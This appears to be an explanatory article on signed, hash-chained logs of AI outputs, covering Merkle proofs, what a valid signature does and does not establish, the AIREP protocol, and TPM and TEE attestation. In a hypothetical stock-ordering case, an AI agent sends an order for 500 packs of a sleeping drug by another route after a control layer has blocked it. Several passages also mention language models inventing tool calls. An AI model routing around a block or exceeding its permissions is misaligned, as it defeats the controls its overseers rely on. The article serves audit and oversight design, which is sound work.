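# Signed logs of AI outputs: device keys, self-checks and independent verification

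## Signatures, hash chains and the parties to a signed log

A signed log of AI outputs is a sequence of records of what an AI system produced. A machine signs each record with a secret key and links it to the previous record, so that a later change leaves a mismatch a program can detect. The AI system may be a language model behind an online service, an agent (a language model that acts through software tools) or a model on a chip in someone's office. Ordinary server logs don't convince anyone who distrusts the company that keeps them. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2026) calls these logs self-certifying, because whoever writes one can also rewrite it.

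Their alternative is a design that has not yet become a product. For each answer, a security chip in the user's machine signs a record containing the time, a hash of the question, a hash of the answer, a fingerprint of the model's weights, a device identifier, the software version and the precision at which the model ran. A hash chain links each record to the previous one. An auditor or a court then works through five checks, starting with the chip maker's certificate and ending with the text of the answer. The hash, signature, certificate and chain each serve a different purpose, and a log can fail at any one of them.

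### Hashes, keys and certificates

A cryptographic hash function turns a string of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) require that the function be easy to compute and that nobody can feasibly find two different strings with the same hash. Such pairs, called collisions, must exist because there are more possible documents than hashes. SHA-256, a common choice in the AI logs discussed below, produces a hash of 256 bits, or 32 bytes, whether the input is a one-word answer or a whole book. Changing one letter of the book produces an entirely different hash. Someone who kept only the hash can therefore check later that a document is the same one, without having stored or read it.

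Anyone can compute a hash, so a hash doesn't show who wrote a document. To show that, the writer needs a key pair, which consists of a secret private key and a matching public key that anyone may have. The writer uses the private key to produce a signature for a message, and anyone with the public key, the message and the signature can check whether the signature is valid. In practice the signer usually signs the message's hash. In a log of AI outputs, the private key is called the device key, and the component that holds it and signs each output is called the on-device signer.

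All this depends on the mathematical assumption that nobody can forge a signature without the private key. OpenAI and Anthropic reported, in a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography, that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They published no methods, and they say the findings do not affect the US post-quantum standards (algorithms built to withstand quantum computers). That is a good reason to use those standards for a log that must still be reliable in ten years. But most problems with signed logs arise even when signatures cannot be forged.

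A public key is a number that doesn't identify its owner. A certificate is a statement, signed by someone else, that the key belongs to a particular device or company. To check the certificate, the verifier needs the signer's public key, which may have its own certificate, and so on up to a key that the verifier accepts without further proof, called the trust root. Certification authorities sign certificates for websites. For a device, the signer is typically the chip's manufacturer, and the first of Vinjam and Narukulla's five checks follows the chip's certificates up to the manufacturer's published root. Some chips also offer attestation, a signed statement about which software is running and which keys the hardware holds.

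### Five signed answers

Suppose a device on a pharmacy's counter runs a language model that answers the staff's questions about medicines. One morning it answers five questions. The third is about the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for an adult, and the device answers 8 grams, twice the usual limit. Some weeks later an auditor asks for the log. The pharmacy hands over the file and a verification script, which recomputes the hashes, checks the signatures and reports whether the log passes.

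Each record m_i holds a number, a time, the question and the answer. The device computes

h_i = H(h_{i-1} || m_i)

where || means writing one string after the other. The starting value h_0 can be any fixed string; the open-source library that accompanies *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the word "GENESIS". The device then signs h_i with the device key, which gives the signature s_i, and stores m_i, h_i and s_i together. Since h_3 goes into h_4 and h_4 into h_5, the last hash depends on every character of all five records, and a signature on h_5 is in effect a signature on the whole log.

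The script starts at the top of the file. For each entry, it recomputes the hash from the stored previous hash and the record, compares the result with the stored h_i, and verifies s_i with the device's public key. Suppose the auditor also wrote down h_5 on the day itself and can compare it with the h_5 in the file. The pharmacy then changes the 8 in answer 3 to a 4. The auditor's findings depend on how much else the pharmacy changes.

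| What the pharmacy alters | Hash check | Signature check | Auditor's own copy of h_5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 3 | fails at entry 3 | passes | matches |
| Answer 3 and h_3 | fails at entry 4 | fails at entry 3 | matches |
| Answer 3 and h_3 to h_5 | passes | fails at entries 3, 4 and 5 | differs |
| Answer 3, h_3 to h_5, and new signatures from the device key | passes | passes | differs |

No single column detects all four edits. An auditor who only compares the last hash misses the crudest edit, because the pharmacy did not change h_5, and one who only runs the script misses the most thorough edit.

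The library's `verify_log` function replays the chain and returns the number of events it checked and the position of the first mismatch. In *enclawed* (2026), a security layer for AI assistants, editing a record in place causes a mismatch at the next record, whose copy of the previous hash is no longer correct. A mismatch can also occur without tampering, if two processes write at the same moment and both build on the same previous hash. To prevent this, *enclawed* queues all writes. It also sorts the fields of each record before hashing, since the same data in a different order would give a different hash.

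The last row of the table is the one that matters when the operator is under suspicion. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening layer for AI agents that design genetic sequences, acknowledges that one administrator controls both its log and the verifier, and can rewrite the log from any entry onward and recompute the chain. The chain reveals accidental changes and tampering by outsiders, but detecting a rewrite by the administrator requires a copy of the latest hash held by someone else.

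The same condition applies to experiments on tampering. *CUSTOS* (2026), a design for forensic logging, ran 1,000 trials on a log of 10,000 entries that anchored its state every 1,000 records. Each trial altered a field, deleted an entry or replaced the identity of the acting party, then tested whether the next anchor exposed the change. The paper claims to detect only changes made after anchoring, and only while the signing key remains uncompromised. The trials cover the cases in the upper rows of the table, but not the case in the fourth row.

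The script also needs the device's public key. If it reads the key from the same file as the records, the pharmacy could make a new key pair, sign five invented answers and put the new public key at the top of the file, and every check would pass. *AccretionLink* (2026), which describes signed records on a phone, requires the party relying on the check to supply the key, because a key found only in the untrusted file does not authenticate an identity established beforehand.

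### Merkle trees and short proofs

Proving that an entry belongs to a hash chain takes more data as the log grows. To show that entry 3 belongs under a given h_5, the pharmacy has to supply every entry from the third onward. That is little data for five answers, but in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach calculated that it would take about 800 megabytes to prove that one randomly chosen event is in a log of 80 million. Their tree-based prototype did the same with 3 kilobytes.

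The tree is a Merkle tree. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a specification for public logs of web certificates, give the version in the following example. Hash each entry to get a leaf, hash neighbouring leaves in pairs, hash the results in pairs, and go on until one hash remains, the root. Leaves have the form H(00 || entry) and all higher nodes the form H(01 || left || right). The different first byte stops a forger from passing off an inner node as an entry. If the number of entries isn't a power of two, the left branch takes the largest power of two below it, so with the pharmacy's five answers four go left and the fifth stands alone:

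- leaves a_1 to a_5, one for each record
- b = H(01 || a_1 || a_2) and c = H(01 || a_3 || a_4)
- d = H(01 || b || c)
- root r_5 = H(01 || d || a_5)

An inclusion proof shows that one entry is in the log. For entry 3 it consists of a_4, b and a_5. The auditor hashes record 3 to get a_3, combines a_3 with a_4 to get c, combines c with b to get d, and combines d with a_5. If the result equals the root she already holds, record 3 is in the log exactly as she has it. If her copy had a 4 in place of the 8, the result would differ. She never sees the other four answers, which is useful when they concern other people's medicines.

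A consistency proof shows that a longer log begins with all the entries of a shorter one. Suppose the auditor visited after the third answer and kept the root at that point, r_3 = H(01 || b || a_3). The proof linking it to r_5 consists of the four hashes a_3, a_4, b and a_5. She rebuilds r_3 from b and a_3, and r_5 from all four. If both match the original roots, the first three entries are the same in both versions. A pharmacy that changed entry 3 in the meantime would need a collision in the hash function to find four values that produce both roots.

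The proofs stay short because each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. A log of 2^20 entries, a little over a million, has 20 levels above the leaves, so an inclusion proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Doubling the log adds 32 bytes to the proof. A consistency proof needs at most one hash more than the number of levels, which is 21 hashes, or 672 bytes, for this log. In a plain chain of the same length, the proof for a random entry would average about half a million hashes, or nearly 17 megabytes.

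A proof of either kind is only as trustworthy as the root it leads to, so the log needs a signed summary that others can keep. This summary is usually called a checkpoint, which IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft internet standard, defines as a description of the log's complete state at some time. In practice, a checkpoint contains the log's length, its latest hash (the root, if the log is a tree) and a signature. Some designs combine chain and tree. *Mandato* (2026), which logs the decisions of a system that authorizes AI agents' actions, chains every record and periodically seals a Merkle root over a batch of records. Signing less often also saves computation. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, and 10,500 once the signing was moved elsewhere.

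### Who controls what

Hash-chained logs predate the AI systems that now use them. Haber and Stornetta wanted a digital equivalent of the bound laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to insert an entry later. It had to hold even if the time-stamping service colluded with its customer, so they put data from earlier requests into each new certificate. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020), the company Surety has used the scheme since 1995 and has published its current hash in the New York Times. Schneier and Kelsey's *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999) addresses an attacker who takes over a previously uncompromised machine. It protects the entries made before the attack by replacing the key after every entry. Crosby and Wallach distrusted the logger from the start, and argued that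 a log is not tamper-evident unless someone audits it, however good its hashes.

So the three papers disagree about which party may cheat, and the pharmacy's log raises the same issue with five parties.

The device holds the device key and produces the signatures. The operator, here the pharmacy, runs the device, and the log is supposed to show the operator's conduct. Yet the operator controls the power switch, the disk where the log is stored, the input questions, much of the software around the on-device signer, and which file to hand over. The manufacturer made the chip and signs the certificate for its key, so anyone with the manufacturer's signing key could certify a device that doesn't exist. The auditor controls her own computer, the list of public keys she accepts, and any hashes she kept from earlier visits. A witness is an outside party that signs checkpoints after checking that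 each one extends the last. It needs its own key and a record of the previous checkpoint, but it doesn't need to read any answers.

These are roles, and one company can fill several. If the firm that built the pharmacy's device also runs it and wrote the verification script, an auditor who runs that script still has to trust the firm at every step, despite the cryptography.

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) is unusually explicit about what must still be trusted. The system seals records of AI-agent runs, and in testing its verifier rejected all three kinds of tampering. Its guarantees require that the recording software observe the agent faithfully and that nothing selectively drop events on the way. The holder of the signing key must be honest. The time-stamping service, the log's operator and its witnesses must follow their protocols, and the storage must keep what it receives.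 The verifier must also have obtained the trusted key independently of the file being checked. The condition about the key holder is the hardest to remove, because a dishonest holder can sign a false record that no later check will detect.

Every signed log depends on a version of that list, though it is usually unwritten. The pharmacy's script can print "pass" five times for an answer the device never gave. Those five lines count as evidence only if the auditor already believes certain things about the key, the check and the records that other people kept.

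## What a valid signature on an AI output establishes

The auditor at the pharmacy wants to conclude that, on a particular morning, the model on the counter gave 8 grams as the maximum daily dose of paracetamol. What she has is a signature that verifies. To get from the signature to the conclusion, and to the broader ones people often draw, she needs some or all of six premises:

1. The mathematics checks: the signature fits the record and the public key, and nobody could have made it without the private key.
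2. Only this device holds the private key.
3. The device signs only what the named software produced.
4. The software recorded what happened.
5. The log leaves nothing out.
6. The auditor reads the same log as everyone else.

The first four premises are enough to support the claim that the device gave this answer. The claim that it gave only one dangerous answer that morning also requires the fifth. The sixth matters once several people rely on the log, for example when an insurer and a regulator each receive a copy. The verification script tests only whether the signature matches the record and the key, which is half of premise 1.

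### The mathematics and the key

The auditor can repeat the arithmetic on her own computer, but the evidence that nobody can forge a signature is that years of attacks have failed. OpenAI and Anthropic say that the weaknesses they found lie in the mathematics underlying cryptographic algorithms and have always existed. The US National Security Agency called the discoveries a "significant threat", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. The companies have not named the algorithms, so an operator can't yet check whether the findings affect its log. If they affect a signature scheme, old logs would be compromised as well as new ones, because a forger could write new records with old dates.

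Even a sound algorithm leaves a smaller gap. The standard definition of unforgeability requires that an outsider be unable to get a new message to pass under one fixed public key. It doesn't require that the outsider be unable to construct a second key pair under which someone else's existing signature also passes. *Key Substitution in the Symbolic Analysis of Cryptographic Protocols (extended version)* (2007) discusses this attack and a variant in which the intruder also changes the message, and reports that common algorithms such as RSA and DSS permit the variant. A firm could use the attack to pass off another firm's signed answers as its own, but only to a reader who accepts the public key from whoever claims the signature.

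*Signature validation*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines validation as the mathematical verification of a signature plus "appropriate assurances". Barker's *Recommendation for Obtaining Assurances for Digital Signature Applications* lists four of these assurances, all of which come from outside the pharmacy's file: that the algorithm's parameters are valid, that the public key is valid, that the owner possesses the private key, and who the owner is.

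Even the full list does not establish premise 2, because it shows possession of the key but not sole possession. A copied key makes the same signatures as the original. According to Schneier (2000), in *CRYPTO-GRAM, November 15, 2000*, a signature proves only that the private key was in some computer when that computer calculated the signature. The usual evidence that no other computer has the key is that hardware generated it internally and never exports it, but thieves have stolen keys from such hardware. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) states that a product can follow the standard and still be insecure.

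Some designs give up premise 2 from the start. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs an agent's tools stamps each tool call with an HMAC, a code made and checked with the same secret. The HMAC works well for the paper's aim of catching language models that invent tool calls, because the model never sees the secret. It is much less useful to an outside auditor, because anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one.

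### From the signer to the event

A signing chip signs whatever bytes reach it. Schneier objects that a secure module for the key still relies on an untrusted computer for its input and output, so a rogue program can show one message and have the module sign another. If someone at the pharmacy typed "4 grams" into a text file and sent it to the chip, the signature would be valid. Attestation is the main evidence for premise 3, but it helps only if it covers the whole path from the model to the on-device signer.

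Careful record-keeping can strengthen the evidence of what happened, but it doesn't amount to proof. *CATP* (2026), a design for authorizing agents' actions locally, issues receipts that tie each decision to the exact action and the policy in force at the time. Each receipt copies the policy's fingerprint from the original log entry instead of recomputing it from the current policy file, so later policy changes don't affect it. *CATP* acknowledges that a receipt cannot independently prove that the host machine ran the steps in the stated order or that the host was honest.

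Most designs simply assume premise 4. *AuditWeave* (2026), an evidence layer for AI-assisted data work, lists honest recording among its assumptions. Figuera (2026) argues in *Notarized Agents* that this assumes away the main problem, because when an agent misbehaves, the misbehaving code also writes the trace.

Figuera's remedy is Sello, a proposed protocol in which the service that an agent calls signs a receipt with its own key. The receipt holds the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a public log. Neither the agent nor its operator can forge such a receipt. Figuera acknowledges that an agent leaves no receipts if it avoids participating services, that services can collude with the operator, and that they currently have no reason to issue receipts.

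The remedy is of little use to the pharmacy, because its device calls no outside service. The only other party involved is the person who asked the question. Unless that person kept a copy of the answer, the auditor can only trust the software or rerun the model to see whether it produces 8 grams again.

Premises 5 and 6 concern the whole log, so a signature on one record provides no evidence for either. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) borrows a distinction from financial auditing between occurrence (the recorded events happened) and completeness (every event was recorded). No field in a log reveals an event that nobody recorded, and Zhao proves that any claim of completeness requires an independent record. Premise 6 could fail if the pharmacy kept two logs that agree up to the second answer and differ from the third onward, and signed both with the device key. Both logs would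 pass verification. To catch this, someone has to compare copies, or a witness has to refuse to sign the second version.

### Authorship and truth

People tend to read six different things into a valid signature. It contributes very unequally to them.

| Property | What a valid signature contributes | What else the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The record has not changed since signing | The right public key |
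| Use of a key | Some holder of the private key signed | A sound algorithm |
| Authorship | A link to a key, not to a party | Premise 2, and proof of whose key it is |
| Time | The date the signer chose to write | A clock the signer doesn't control |
| Completeness | Nothing | A second record |
| Truth | Nothing | Independent evidence of the event |

Existing measures mostly cover the top row. *Auditable Agents* (2026) grades logs from level 0 (no protection) through append-only and hash-chained to level 3 (signed). A log of five invented answers can reach level 3. The paper also found that only two of the approaches it surveyed protected their records. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) is broader. For each of fourteen mechanisms, it gives the claim the mechanism supports, the assumption behind that claim and what the mechanism fails to establish. A signature supports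 provenance if the link between key and party is reliable, but it doesn't establish that the signer was honest.

Barker (2009) says that a signing date inside a signed message gives no assurance unless the reader can trust the accuracy of the time. Barker offers two remedies. If the auditor sends the device a fresh random number and the signed record contains it, the signature must have been made after the number was generated. If an outside time-stamping authority then signs the record, the signature must have been made before the stamp. NIST (2025) has proposed withdrawing Barker's document because other standards bodies now give fuller guidance on time-stamping.

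The difference between authorship and truth has had a formal treatment since 1992. Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, write "A says s" when party A makes statement s, and "K speaks for A" when a reader may treat whatever K says as coming from A. Then

K says s, and K speaks for A, together imply A says s.

The logic has no general rule for inferring s from "A says s". The exception is delegation, in which a party appoints its own representative. If A says that B speaks for A, then B does speak for A.

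The third record in the pharmacy's log has one "says" inside another:

device key says (model says (the maximum is 8 grams)).

With premise 2 and a certificate, the auditor can replace "device key" with "device". To remove the outer "says" and conclude that the model gave this answer, she also needs premises 3 and 4. Lampson and colleagues treat this as one party quoting another, and warn that the quoting party may be mistaken or lying. If she removed the inner "says" as well, she would be concluding that 8 grams is the correct dose, which is false. Asking whether the log is true can therefore mean asking whether the model gave the recorded answer or whether that answer is correct. The auditor cares about the first question because she is looking for accurate records of false answers.

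Checking whether the answer is right requires a different tool. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) says that signatures and logs can't prove in advance that an action will be correct or safe, and proposes that agents attach a short cryptographic proof that the action meets a formal specification. A rule capping the dose at 4 grams would have caught the third answer, but the method can check only rules that someone has formalized.

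### Three hard cases

Suppose the pharmacy's manager learns of the mistake before the auditor arrives, enters "4 grams" into the signer and rebuilds the log with the device key. The new log is intact and signed with the right key, but the event it describes never happened. The signature still has some value, because it ties the false statement to the pharmacy's key. If the customer has a photograph of the screen, the pharmacy will find it hard to blame someone else.

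In the next case, the output is correct but the software is wrong. The log lists a tested medical model, but the pharmacy has quietly installed a cheaper one, which outputs "4 grams". The answer did come from the device, and checking the text won't reveal the swap. The harm arises when the auditor predicts future performance, because she takes a run of good answers as evidence about a model that never produced them. Zhao's test of whether the deployed agent is the documented one compares the identifiers of the model, its tools and its controls in each run record with the versions in force. Those identifiers can be trusted only as far as premise 3 holds.

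In the hardest case, every record is true. Suppose the pharmacy also uses an agent to order stock. A control layer refuses an order for 500 packs of a sleeping drug and signs the decision "blocked", but the agent sends the order to the supplier by another route. All six premises can hold for the log of decisions, since the layer did decide to block the order. The reader goes wrong by treating the record of that decision as evidence that the order was never sent.

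Zhao gives a similar example about approvals, constructed for teaching. A firm claims that a person approves every external email. Its agent sends an attachment to a press address after someone clicks "confirm" in the chat window, and the agent's log accurately records the click. The mail gateway logs the delivery, but the authorization server, which issues the approvals that the firm's policy requires, has no record of one for this email. If the server's log is complete, this one email contradicts the claim, whatever other records are missing. Supporting the claim would require evidence about every email in the period, and without it the verdict is "undecidable".

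### AIREP

Abak (2026), in *AIREP*, builds a protocol around the sleeping-drug problem. Its starting point is that a decision does not imply delivery of an instruction, delivery does not imply execution, execution does not imply the intended effect, and the effect does not imply that the decision was right. AIREP therefore has four families of record:

- A Decision record reports what the control layer decided, for example to release, block or defer, and on what stated policy basis.
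- A Control record reports what happened to the resulting instruction: the issuer dispatched it, the receiver got it, or delivery failed. Dispatch is not evidence of receipt.
- An Execution record is the executor's own account of the action, which it executed, failed to complete or suppressed.
- An Effect record reports the state that someone observed afterwards, and declares whether the observer was independent of the executor.

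The protocol includes the record's type in what it hashes and signs. The hash covers the text "AIREP/0.2/hash/" followed by the family name and the record, and the signature uses a similar tag, so nobody can present a signature on a Decision as one on an Execution. Control and Execution records also carry hashes of the authorized and the executed action. If the agent had permission to order 50 packs and ordered 500, the two hashes differ. Matching hashes show that the two reports agree, but they don't prove that anything happened.

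The Decision record is the only record of the blocked order. AIREP's reconciler, the program that compares the records, marks absent evidence as missing and does not assume that the block worked. That is the right behaviour, but it won't reveal an order that went through anyway unless the supplier or another party contributes a record. *Agent Control Delivery Evidence* (2026), a companion draft by Abak that the IETF has not endorsed, likewise disclaims proof of physical effects.

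Separately from its family, each record earns one of three assurance classes:

- Core establishes that the record has an accepted structure and consistent hashes. It establishes neither who wrote the record nor how recent it is, and an attacker can fabricate a whole new chain that qualifies.
- Authenticated adds authorship under a key that the verifier has accepted as the producer's and that current policy has not revoked. A key that the producer merely declares inside the record doesn't count. After a revocation the record drops to Core, whatever date it carries.
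- Witnessed adds an independent witness's signature on the latest hash of the chain. It establishes that the chain is fresh and that nobody has cut off its end, relative to the point the witness signed.

Measured against the six premises, Core does not cover the signature. Authenticated covers the arithmetic in premise 1 but relies on the verifier to supply the link between key and producer. Witnessed partly helps with time and with premises 5 and 6, but a dishonest witness can sign two conflicting versions, and events that never entered the chain stay invisible. No class addresses premises 3 and 4, and Abak states explicitly that a key holder can issue a correctly signed false report. Every record must also list what it does and does not cover. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) notes that such explicit limits already appeared in earlier work, including Brömme's. They help protect against careless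 reading, but the producer writes them, so a dishonest one can misstate them.

AIREP is experimental, and Abak has done most of the testing. Two outsiders have written implementations. Emek Can Doğru built a program that produces records under version 0.1.2, and both reference verifiers accepted its output at the first attempt. His work also showed that the specification for that version was ambiguous about which bytes to sign. Joel Hillier built a verifier for version 0.2, which matched the expected results in 17 of 18 cases. In the remaining case the key was already revoked, so Hillier's program did not check the signature and reported "not evaluated", where the expected result was "pass". Abak attributes the mismatch to the expected result. Because the two programs target different versions, Abak reports no interoperability between independent implementations of the same version.

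## Where a device key gets its authority

AIREP leaves each verifier to decide which keys belong to which producer, and the pharmacy's auditor must make the same decision. A chain of certificates helps her only if it ends at a trust root she already accepts. The root is usually a public key she stored in advance, but it can also be a party or a physical fact, for example that a passive optical splitter cannot alter the data it copies.

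*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (IETF RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, treats trust as a decision and trustworthiness as a property of the system being judged. A trust root is used in making the decision. Chip designers use the similar phrase "root of trust" for parts of the device itself. The Trusted Computing Group's *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation* (2024) lists three: the code that measures the first changeable software, the protected storage for the measurements, and the mechanism that signs them. The auditor's trust root is a key that gives her grounds to rely on these parts, which she does not hold herself.

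### Five grounds for accepting a key

The simplest certificate is one that the device signs with its own key. It might name "Counter 1, High Street Pharmacy", but it proves only that whoever wrote the name had the private key. Anyone can make one under any name, and an auditor can check it without holding anything beforehand. It does link records, since all those that verify under the same key came from a holder of that key. Some real systems require even less proof. According to Microsoft's *Key Attestation*, an administrator can set Windows Server to accept, without proof, a computer's claim that its key comes from a security chip.

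The auditor can accept the device's public key on her first visit and require the same key afterwards, as the remote-login program SSH does with a server's key. From then on, a stranger can't substitute another key without her noticing. But the pharmacy operates the device and arranges the first visit, so it could show her the key of a laptop in the back office instead. If the key changes later, she also can't tell an honest repair from a swap.

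An operator with many devices often runs its own certificate authority and signs a certificate for each device it installs. The Trusted Computing Group compares this owner-signed identity to an asset tag. A verifier needs the authority's public key to check a certificate, and outsiders can't forge one without the matching private key. But the operator can certify any key it likes, so when a log is supposed to show the operator's own conduct, the certificate only makes it hard for the operator to disown the key later.

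An auditor is in a better position if she enrolls the device herself. Birkholz and colleagues describe a verifier that stores the device's own public key as trusted, after checking with the maker or examining that specific device. She then trusts one machine instead of everything the maker ever sold, but each device requires a visit or an inquiry.

The hardware maker can remove most of that work by endorsing the key. At the factory, it signs a certificate that typically contains the model name, the serial number and the public half of a key whose private half stays in the chip. By signing, the maker vouches that the key belongs to a genuine chip of that model. The auditor needs the maker's root key beforehand to check the certificate. The operator can't produce a valid certificate for a key on a laptop, but the maker could, as could anyone who stole the maker's signing key.

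The factory is another weak point. If the maker generates keys outside the chip and copies them in, the private key is unencrypted at some point before it reaches the chip, perhaps protected only by a locked door. Encrypting it for transport requires another key, which also has to be delivered securely. Generating the key inside the chip avoids both problems, but Birkholz and colleagues point out that the maker must still keep track of the public key. Otherwise an attacker could substitute their own public key and have the maker endorse it.

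An industry trust list extends the same idea to many makers. C2PA, a coalition that publishes a standard for signed statements of origin on photos, videos and AI-generated images, keeps a list of certificate authorities. Software that checks a picture looks for a chain from the signing key to an authority on the list, so it needs a current copy. The chain indicates that a listed authority issued a certificate to the named signer. Any listed authority can issue a false certificate, so adding authorities lets the software recognize more genuine devices but also increases the number of possible forgers. A list covers more devices than a single maker's endorsement, but how well each device guards its key depends on what the list's keeper requires for admission.

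### The roles in attestation

A maker's certificate identifies a chip but leaves open what software is running. Attestation addresses that question, and RFC 9334 divides the work among several roles:

- The Attester is the device. It produces Evidence, a set of claims about its own state.
- The Endorser, usually the chip maker, vouches for the device's ability to measure software and sign the results.
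- The Reference Value Provider supplies the expected measurements. For the pharmacy this could be the firm that wrote the device's software.
- The Verifier compares the Evidence with the reference values under a stated policy and issues an Attestation Result.
- The Relying Party acts on the result. This is the auditor.

Two other roles belong to whoever writes the Verifier's policies and whoever writes the Relying Party's. One party can fill several roles. For example, an auditor with the right software can be her own Verifier.

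If someone other than the auditor verifies the Evidence, the messages can take two routes. In the passport model, the device sends its Evidence to the Verifier, receives a signed result and shows it to whoever asks. In the background-check model, the device gives the Evidence to the auditor, who forwards it to the Verifier. Either way, she needs only the Verifier's key, and the Verifier handles the chip makers' keys. The Verifier then becomes her trust root, so if the pharmacy runs it, she can trust the result only as much as she trusts the pharmacy.

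### The Trusted Platform Module

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security processor that comes as a separate chip or as part of a larger one. Suppose the pharmacy's device contains one. The path from the chip maker to the log has five steps.

Each TPM has an **endorsement key** whose private half never leaves the chip, and the maker typically issues a certificate for the public half. According to a TPM tutorial on broken-by-design.fr, endorsement keys can generally only decrypt, so the chip generally can't prove its identity by signing something with this key.

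**Measuring the software.** When the device starts, each stage of software hashes the next stage before running it. The TPM folds each hash m into a register P:

P_new = H(P_old || m)

This is the same construction as the hash chain in the pharmacy's log. If the device measures a boot loader a, an operating system b and an application c, in that order, the register's final value is H(H(H(P_0 || a) || b) || c). Software that runs later can add a measurement but can't remove an earlier one. The device also keeps an event log, a readable list of the measurements, which a verifier can replay to check whether it produces the same register value.

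Nothing measures the first code that runs, so the verifier has to trust the maker about it. The register also covers only what the boot stages measure. If they stop measuring at the operating system and nothing hashes the model's weights, the pharmacy can swap the model without changing any register.

**The attestation key.** The device asks the TPM to create a second key pair, for signing reports about the registers. The TPM won't use this attestation key to sign a counterfeit report composed outside the chip. At this point the auditor has no evidence that the new key is in a TPM and not just an ordinary key in a file.

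A verifier can check that an attestation key is in the same TPM as an endorsement key. She obtains the endorsement key's certificate, the attestation key's public half and that key's listed properties, and checks the certificate against the maker's root. Then she picks a random secret and encrypts it to the endorsement key, together with the attestation key's name, which is a hash of its public half and properties. The TPM decrypts the message and releases the secret only if it also holds the key with that name. If the device sends the right secret back, both keys are in the same chip. The TPM commands for the two halves of this exchange are `TPM2_MakeCredential` and `TPM2_ActivateCredential`.

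**The quote.** The auditor now sends a nonce n, a fresh random number. The TPM answers with a signed report called a quote:

q = Sign_AK(H(registers) || n || counters)

According to broken-by-design.fr, the signed data also include the firmware version, the time since the TPM started, counters for reboots and suspensions, and a flag for whether the clock might have gone backwards. The auditor verifies the signature, checks for her nonce, replays the event log and compares the measurements with the reference values.

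The nonce rules out last month's quote, but it doesn't show when the device took the measurements, which may have been at startup weeks earlier. If the reboot counter read 41 in January and 44 in March, the device has probably restarted three times, and the January quote no longer describes the running software.

The log needs its own signing key, because the attestation key is for signing the TPM's own reports. The device creates this new key, the device key, inside the TPM. The attestation key then signs a statement of the device key's properties, including that nobody can move it to another chip. Microsoft uses this arrangement so that a certificate authority can conclude that any use of the new key happened in that TPM. The chain runs from the maker's root to the endorsement key, through the challenge to the attestation key, then to the device key, and from there to the record with the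 8 grams in it.

A virtual TPM is software that offers a virtual machine the same commands as a physical TPM. The Trusted Computing Group warns that its chain of trust need not start in hardware. An auditor who accepts quotes from a virtual TPM is therefore trusting whoever runs the host machine, unless further hardware evidence covers that host.

### Reports from TEEs and GPUs

A TPM reports on how a whole machine started. A trusted execution environment (TEE) isolates one program or virtual machine from the rest of the system and from its administrator, and reports on that part. A TEE suits an AI service in a rented data centre, where the customer has never seen the machine.

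A generic diagram from MIT CSAIL shows a shorter chain than the TPM's. The manufacturer's root key signs a certificate for an attestation key inside tamper-resistant hardware. The attestation key then signs a report containing a hash of the isolated software and data that ties the report to a key exchange with the verifier. A verifier who trusts the manufacturer's root key can check both the certificate and the report.

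Products differ in where they keep the attestation key. Intel's TDX keeps it in a separate isolated program, the quoting enclave, which signs reports for virtual machines. On AMD's SEV-SNP, the firmware derives the key from secrets unique to the chip and from the version of the security firmware. Updating the security firmware therefore produces a new key, and a verifier can refuse reports from a version with known flaws.

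Large models run mostly on GPUs, so a report on the main processor covers only part of the computation that produces an answer. Each Nvidia data-centre GPU from the H100 onward has its own signing key, with certificates that lead to Nvidia's root. Software in the isolated virtual machine opens an encrypted session with the GPU, sends a nonce and receives a signed report on the GPU's firmware and configuration. The verifier compares that report with Nvidia's reference values.

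The auditor now has two reports and two makers to trust, and she also needs evidence that the two chips work together. Sending both chips the same nonce isn't enough, because chips in different buildings could both answer it. RFC 9334 describes a composite device, in which a lead Attester collects Evidence from the other components and reports on the layout of the whole. The isolated virtual machine can be the lead Attester. Its software checks the GPU's report over the encrypted session and doesn't load the model if the check fails. The processor's report includes a hash of this software, so the auditor can see which checking code ran.

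### Tying the key to a machine, a program and a boot

The certificates and the report can all be valid without showing what the log's key is tied to. The auditor needs separate evidence that the key signs for this machine, that it does so while this software is running, and that it has done so since the current boot.

Showing that a key belongs to a particular machine takes more than showing that its chip is genuine. The pharmacy could buy a second device of the same model, keep it in the back office and present that device's valid certificate. Birkholz and colleagues make the same point about company networks, where an employer wants to admit only the laptops it owns, but relying on the maker's endorsement would let in every healthy laptop of that brand. The auditor therefore needs the serial number or chip identifier of the device on the counter, from a source she trusts. This is difficult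 in a public cloud because customers depend on the cloud provider for the machine's identifier and location, as Sardar (2025) notes in *Security Considerations for Confidential Computing*.

For the tie to the software, compare two statements about the TPM: a quote shows which programs the device measured, and the certified properties show that the device key can't leave the chip. Both can be true while some other program on the device uses the key. The TPM can close this gap with a policy that permits use of the key only while chosen registers have the approved values. A TEE can close it by generating the key pair in its own isolated memory. It then computes

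d = H(n || pk)

from the auditor's nonce n and the new public key pk, and puts d into a field of the report that the software may fill as it likes. The hardware signs the software's measurement M together with d. The auditor recomputes d from the nonce and the public key she received. If it matches, software with measurement M, on a genuine chip, asked for a report about this key after she sent the nonce.

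DICE, a Trusted Computing Group scheme for devices too small for a TPM, ties a device's key to its firmware by deriving the key from a device secret and a hash of the firmware. Changing the firmware therefore changes the key. However, basic DICE relies on the device's own software to keep the key from leaking.

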